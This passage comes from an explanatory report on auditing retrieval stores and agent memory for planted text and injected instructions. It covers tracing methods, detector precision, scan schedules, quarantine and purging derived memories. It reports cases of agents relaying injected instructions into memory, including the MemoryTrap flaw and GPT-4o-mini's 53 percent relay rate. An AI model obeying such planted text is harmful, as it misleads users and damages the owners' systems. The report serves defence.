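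### Finding the sentence

Deleting a whole chunk can remove useful text along with one false line. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the responsible words. During normal use, it records the exact prompt and the position of every chunk in it. After a wrong answer, it first hides the words of that answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains them and asks the model again. If the error disappears, the search ends after that one extra model call. If not, it hides up to five chunks in turn, then up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to twelve shorter passages, and finally narrows down the best candidate.

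It can repeat this for three rounds, keeping earlier passages hidden while it looks for the next. In principle, this lets it work through a few copies of the same claim, which a single round of removals can't do. A reviewer who knows that the problem is one account number can restore the correct number and leave the rest of the supplier's page alone.

### What each method needs

Which method to use depends largely on what the owner has logged. In the table, we assume five retrieved entries per question, or four for DriftGuard. For RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, we also assume that the first five texts are all planted and none of the next five are.

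| Method | Needs a reported harm | Records needed | Model calls per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAudit | Yes | Question, output and preferably the retrieved memories | 5 replays, plus contradiction checks across the store |
| DriftGuard | No | Restorable agent states for training; task, history and memories in use | 4 small-model scores at each retrieval, plus one rewrite per flagged memory |
| RAGForensics | Yes | Question and wrong answer | 10 judgements |
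| RAGOrigin | Yes | Question and wrong answer | 2 answers, 2 comparisons and 20 small-model scores |
| RAGCharacter | Yes | Complete prompt with the position of each chunk | 1 to roughly 100 replays |

Each replay in MemAudit may require an agent to repeat a whole multi-step task, so five replays can cost more than all of RAGOrigin's calls. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per event on a machine with eight GPUs, and its calls to GPT-4o-mini cost no more than $0.0004. *AttnTrace* reports that *TracLLM* (2025), a general tracing method tested with 50 retrieved texts per question, takes hundreds of seconds per answer.

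*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) removes the need for an error report in RAG as well. Its method, TRACE, looks for the words in a document that are meant to become the answer. It detected planted texts better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. An owner could run it on the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

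RAGForensics and RAGOrigin require only small records, but they search the store as it is when the audit begins. RAGOrigin still worked after Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question between the error and the audit, but it cannot find a planted page that its author has since deleted or changed back. RAGCharacter would still have the false text because it works from the recorded prompt. For the few questions where an error would be expensive, such as how to pay a supplier, the owner therefore needs to keep either the complete prompt or every version of the entries that went into it.

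## What an audit costs and how often to run one

Most of these methods end with a person reading flagged entries, and the reading time depends mainly on how rare planted text is. In MPBench, PromptArmor caught 67.67 percent of attacks on agents' memories and flagged 1 percent of harmless text. At those rates, a detector run on a hypothetical store of 100,000 chunks, 20 of them planted, would flag about 14 planted chunks and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.3 percent of what the reviewer reads would be planted.

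### Reading time

The table assumes a reviewer needs two minutes per chunk. The second row also assumes that all 20 planted chunks are among 10,000 chunks from untrusted sources.

| What the auditor does | Chunks to read | Planted chunks found | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the whole store | 1,013 | about 14 | 1.3% | 34 hours |
| Scans only the 10,000 untrusted chunks | 113 | about 14 | 12% | 4 hours |
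| Reads 1,000 random chunks | 1,000 | 0.2 on average | 0.02% | 33 hours |

Computing costs little by comparison. At 300 tokens per chunk, a language model must process 30 million tokens to judge the whole store. At £1 per million tokens, that costs £30, perhaps an hour of the reviewer's pay.

Restricting the scan to untrusted sources saves 30 hours but relies on correct source labels. If four of the 20 planted chunks are labeled as trusted, perhaps because someone used a colleague's stolen account, the scan finds about 11 of the 20 and precision falls to 10 percent. Outside text may also trigger more false alarms than in-house text. At a false-positive rate of 3 percent, precision would be about 4 percent.

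The kind of harmless text in a store can matter as much as the number of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this on records of agents' work, 2 percent of which were attacks, a hundred times the planted share in the invented store. One detector, set to catch 80 percent of attacks, raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one, so its precision (the share of alerts that were real attacks) was 7.6 percent. Precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless records were ordinary, and 3.9 percent when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

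A false-positive rate of exactly 1 percent is also hard to achieve in practice. Liu chose each detector's threshold on the same harmless texts used to test it, and notes that this favours the detectors, because an owner has to choose a threshold in advance. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point. Owners should therefore set the threshold on harmless entries from their own store. If a detector flags 20 of 2,000 such entries, its true false-positive rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 percent.

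Random reading hardly ever finds planted text. A sample of 1,000 chunks contains any given chunk with a probability of 1 percent, so the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ = 0.18

For a 95 percent chance of finding a planted chunk, the reviewer would have to read about 14,000 chunks, which takes over 450 hours. If the reviewer reads 1,000 random chunks and finds nothing, the store could still hold as many as 300 planted chunks. A few random chunks are still worth including in each audit because they can reveal problems that no detector looks for.

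### How common planted instructions are

The 20 planted chunks are an assumption. The closest real measurements come from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as instructions to an AI system. Many of the others came from tutorials, source code and news articles about prompt injection.

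The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages and 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or about 8 pages and 11 hosts per million. The paper also gives a total of 2,042 hosts. Most of these came from two search services that Khodayari and colleagues had queried for the phrases, so that total can't be used to calculate a rate, as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* points out.

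Applying the web rate to a store of 100,000 chunks, as if each chunk were a web page, gives an expected 0.8 planted chunks. This estimate is unreliable for several reasons.

Most of the web instructions have a purpose that doesn't exist inside a company. Site operators placed 80.6 percent of them in their own pages, often to disrupt or turn away web scrapers. For example, the most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 1.8 percent came from user contributions such as comments, which are the closest match to a stranger adding text to a shared wiki.

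The instructions are also clustered. One template appeared on 1,463 pages at two hosts. A store that imports such a site could receive hundreds of copies, but most stores would receive none.

The search undercounts because it used known phrases, could miss instructions in other languages, and didn't cover most pages behind a login. It also didn't look for false statements, such as a wrong account number. The rate in a private store could be much higher or lower than on the web, depending on who can add text and what they would gain.

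In April 2026, Google described a similar search of Common Crawl. Most simple phrase matches were harmless, so Google had its Gemini model sort them by intent before people checked the results. Many of the remaining instructions were pranks or attempts to promote a business. The few meant to steal data were crude. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so we can't calculate a rate from this search either.

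An owner can make a better estimate from past audits. If reviewers confirm 14 planted chunks and the detector's recall is 68 percent, the store probably held about 20 of the kind the detector was tested on. It may also hold others of a kind the detector never catches.

### How often to scan

A planted entry can arrive at any time between two scans, so on average it waits half the interval:

average retrievals before the scan = retrievals per day × days between scans / 2

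For a planted hub that comes up 100 times a day, this gives:

| Scan | Average wait | Retrievals on average | Retrievals at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 350 | 700 |
| Daily | 0.5 days | 50 | 100 |

The hub also stays active while its alert waits for a reviewer. One person needs more than four working days to read all 1,013 chunks flagged in the first full scan. A planted hub halfway through the queue would be retrieved another 200 times before anyone read it, so review order matters almost as much as the scan interval.

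An entry's leverage can be used to do the same calculation in money. The false bank page in the earlier example had a leverage of £36,000 a month. On average, it would cost £18,000 before a monthly scan found it and £4,200 before a weekly one did. If somebody planted one such page a year, weekly scans would save £13,800 a year and require 40 more scans, so they would be worth running if each extra scan cost less than £345. This assumes that the scan recognises the page, which requires comparing the account number with the finance department's list.

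Scanning more often doesn't have to produce more false alarms, because the software can store each reviewer's verdict on a chunk with a fingerprint of its text and skip the chunk until the text changes. If 2,000 chunks are new or changed each week, a weekly scan raises about 20 new false alarms, or 40 minutes of reading. A monthly scan would raise about 86 at once. Unchanged chunks need checking again mainly when the detector is updated, which requires a full rescan, or when other entries or users' questions change, because that can change the chunks' hub counts.

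Repeating a scan doesn't make up for low recall, because a detector usually gives the same text the same score. It will probably keep missing the six or seven planted chunks it missed in the first week. A different detector or a new set of test queries is more likely to find them than repeating the same scan daily.

Scans also miss text that is added and removed between runs. If someone plants a page and removes it two days later, a weekly scan has a 29 percent chance of running while the page is there, and a monthly scan has a 7 percent chance. If the store keeps old versions of each page, scanning those as well as the current one solves this.

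### Checking at entry, on a schedule, or at reading

An owner can check text when it enters the store, at intervals, or each time before the system gives it to the model. The table compares the three options for the same store, with 2,000 new or changed chunks a week and 10,000 queries a month that each retrieve five chunks.

| Check | Chunks checked per month | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
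| Admission check | 8,600 | New text waits for the check, and flagged text for a reviewer | Text already in the store, and entries that do harm only together with later ones |
| Weekly scan | 430,000, or 8,600 if it skips unchanged text | None for users, but planted text works until the scan | Text that comes and goes between scans |
| Check at reading | 50,000 | Every answer waits for the check | Entries that no query has retrieved yet |

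A check at read time has the advantage that it can use the user's question, so it can flag a passage about parental leave that also gives payment instructions. But its false alarms affect users immediately. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent per chunk and five chunks per answer, about 4.9 percent of answers, or 490 a month, would lose at least one harmless passage. It therefore makes sense to limit the check to the few queries that lead to a payment, an email or another action that is hard to undo.

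An admission check is the only one of the three that can keep planted text out of the store, but tests that use only embeddings can't reliably separate coordinated groups of planted documents from genuine uploads on new subjects. For agent memory, the model that writes the notes also matters. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, as summarised by trackr.live, Wang and Zhang followed planted text through 950 runs. Claude wrote none of 164 injections into memory, while GPT-4o-mini relayed 53 percent. Sending all memory writes through a model that had passed the test stopped the planted text from spreading. Each of the four defences they tested failed on at least one route into the system, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade them.

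For most stores, it is reasonable to check everything new on admission, have a person approve edits to pages where a bad edit would do serious harm, and scan the store weekly to recount hubs and find problems the admission check missed.

### What to read first

A reviewer with one eight-hour day can read 240 chunks at two minutes each. In the invented store, a sensible order would be:

1. The 50 chunks that come up for the costliest questions, such as how to pay each supplier, whether or not a detector has flagged them.
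2. The 113 flagged chunks of untrusted origin, starting with any that contain an account number, a web address or a dose.
3. The 20 chunks that the most test queries retrieve.
4. Another 37 flagged chunks from trusted sources, newest edits first.
5. Twenty random chunks that no detector has flagged.

The audit starts with the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, because checking them can prevent the most damage and because a detector can easily miss a changed digit. The random chunks have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including planted text, but checking them helps the owner estimate how many pages are outdated or wrong.

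This leaves more than 860 flagged chunks unread, nearly all of them harmless. If the reviewer never gets to them, raising the detector's threshold for trusted sources is better than letting the backlog grow, because people start ignoring alerts that are almost always false.

### Quarantine before deletion

If software deleted everything the detector flagged, the company would lose about 74 useful chunks for each planted one. In Pathak's tests, automatically removing heavily retrieved documents nearly halved a standard score for ranking quality. Quarantine hides an entry from retrieval but keeps its text, so a reviewer can restore it. Until then, users lose as much as if it had been deleted.

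Quarantining an entry before anyone has read it makes sense if

chance it is planted × daily harm if it is > chance it is harmless × daily value if it is

If 1.3 percent of flagged documents are planted, hiding one before anyone reviews it is worthwhile only when the harm it could do is at least about 74 times its value. At 12 percent, seven times is enough. Suppose a detector with 12 percent precision flags a supplier's payment page. The page could cost £1,200 a day if it is planted, and saves staff perhaps £5 a day of looking up details if it is genuine. The software should hide it at once and send staff to the finance department. A flagged glossary that is worth £5 a day and could do at most £2 of harm can stay until somebody reviews it.

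Habler and colleagues mention the milder option of subtracting a penalty from a flagged entry's similarity score so that it ranks lower. This works when better passages can take its place, but if the store has little else on the subject, the entry may still reach the top-k.

Quarantine also keeps the entry available for counterfactual replay. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every revision of a memory but excludes withdrawn ones from normal searches, so auditors can still see the full history.

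Deletion is the right choice when the text itself is dangerous to keep, for example because it contains a password or personal data that the law requires the owner to erase. The owner can still keep its fingerprint so that the admission check recognises an exact copy if someone adds it again.

### Removing what an entry left behind

A planted page that has been removed from its source still reaches the model's prompts until the search index is rebuilt. In a small demonstration in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), Eric (2026) changed a refund policy from 30 to 180 days, rebuilt the index, and then revoked the change. The source showed the correct policy again, but all five test queries still retrieved the false one because the index had not been updated. After another rebuild, none of the queries retrieved it. Five queries are enough to show the mechanism, since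 the retriever always returned the same text.

Agents' memories are harder to clean because agents write new notes from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which software derived 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting an original message did not delete the memories derived from it. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of the database, index files and backups. mem0, a widely used memory program, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. An agent won't act on leftover text it can't search, but restoring a backup can bring back a planted entry.

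In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted source items, corrected them, or made them obsolete by changing a tool the items relied on, then checked six existing memory systems. The systems could still serve 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected items, and 92.4 to 99.7 percent of the later actions used invalid information.

The paper's own method first withdraws the source and everything derived from it. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining valid material, tests each new version, and restores an item only if the items it depends on have also passed. The design guarantees that nothing invalid stays available, but only if there is a complete record of which item came from which.

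The method is less successful at recovering useful material. The table gives the share of repairable derived items that returned to service in each of two benchmarks:

| What happened to the source | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |

Attempting every possible repair would have recovered only slightly more, at a higher cost. If a planted edit has spoiled a useful page, the owner should restore the correct version instead of deleting the page, so that summaries and procedures based on it can be rebuilt from the restored text.

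*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) also describes a system that deletes a message along with everything the model derived from it, and reports that this makes the assistant less useful. The loss can be large when a long summary contains one planted sentence, because the system deletes the whole summary.

Both methods need records of where each note came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that when a summary drops its sources, the owner can no longer trace what to delete. The owner can then restore a snapshot from before the planted entry arrived, but loses every legitimate note written since. Snapshots are useful only if they go back far enough. An owner who scans monthly and keeps snapshots for two weeks will often find that every copy contains the planted entry.

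The owner should first hide the entry and its known descendants from retrieval, then correct the source, and only then rebuild the index, summaries and caches (saved answers that the system reuses). If the source still contains the planted text, the next import will bring it back. This is a risk with outside websites. When Khodayari and colleagues checked copies from a year earlier of pages where they had found instructions, 65.8 percent of those copies already contained instructions.

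Finally, the auditor should repeat the questions that retrieved the entry and check the text that reaches the model, because an administration page may show only that the source is gone. For a stricter check, auditors can copy the method of *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) in a test system. It compares an agent that never saw a piece of information with one that saw it before the source record was deleted. If their answers differ consistently, some trace of it probably remains.

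### What OWASP asks for

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of risks to help developers and security teams set priorities. Two of its 2026 lists include risks to stores. The list for applications built on language models ranks data and model poisoning fifth and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list for agents includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06).

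Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry asks developers to examine stored context as carefully as credentials and running code. The co-lead also asks how many systems let stored context shape an agent's behaviour without enough validation, separation or visibility. The post sets no scan interval or acceptable error rate.

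MemoryTrap is a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After a user approved a routine software installation, planted instructions could reach the agent's permanent memory and affect later work on other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt.

MemoryTrap and MPBench both support OWASP's warning that agents can carry harmful text from one session to the next. There is less evidence for particular defences. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, recommends the five in this table:

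| Recommended defence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check content before storing it | PromptArmor caught about two thirds of attacks in MPBench, but fewer than half of those without explicit signs |
| Separate memories by user and customer | Limits how many people one entry can reach, but doesn't protect the user whose memory it is in |
| Score entries by origin | Worked in Ouyang and Hou's small tests when the list of sources was complete |
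| Let unverified entries fade | Would shorten the life of a dormant planted note, but also of correct notes that people rarely need |
| Have a person review high-risk uses | Practical when there are few of them, and can catch false statements if the reviewer has a reliable source |

Vectorize, another vendor, overstates its case in *OWASP ASI06* (2026) when it says that standard controls against prompt injection don't catch these attacks, since PromptArmor caught most of the attacks in MPBench. For recovery, Vectorize recommends auditing the memory, purging it and returning to an earlier snapshot. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a purge will fail if it removes only the original entry.

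OWASP also offers a free tool, Agent Memory Guard, that can snapshot and restore an agent's memory. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), its developers tested it on 40 hand-picked attack texts. Even a perfect score on 40 texts would be consistent with a true recall of 93 percent on similar attacks, and attackers may write different ones.
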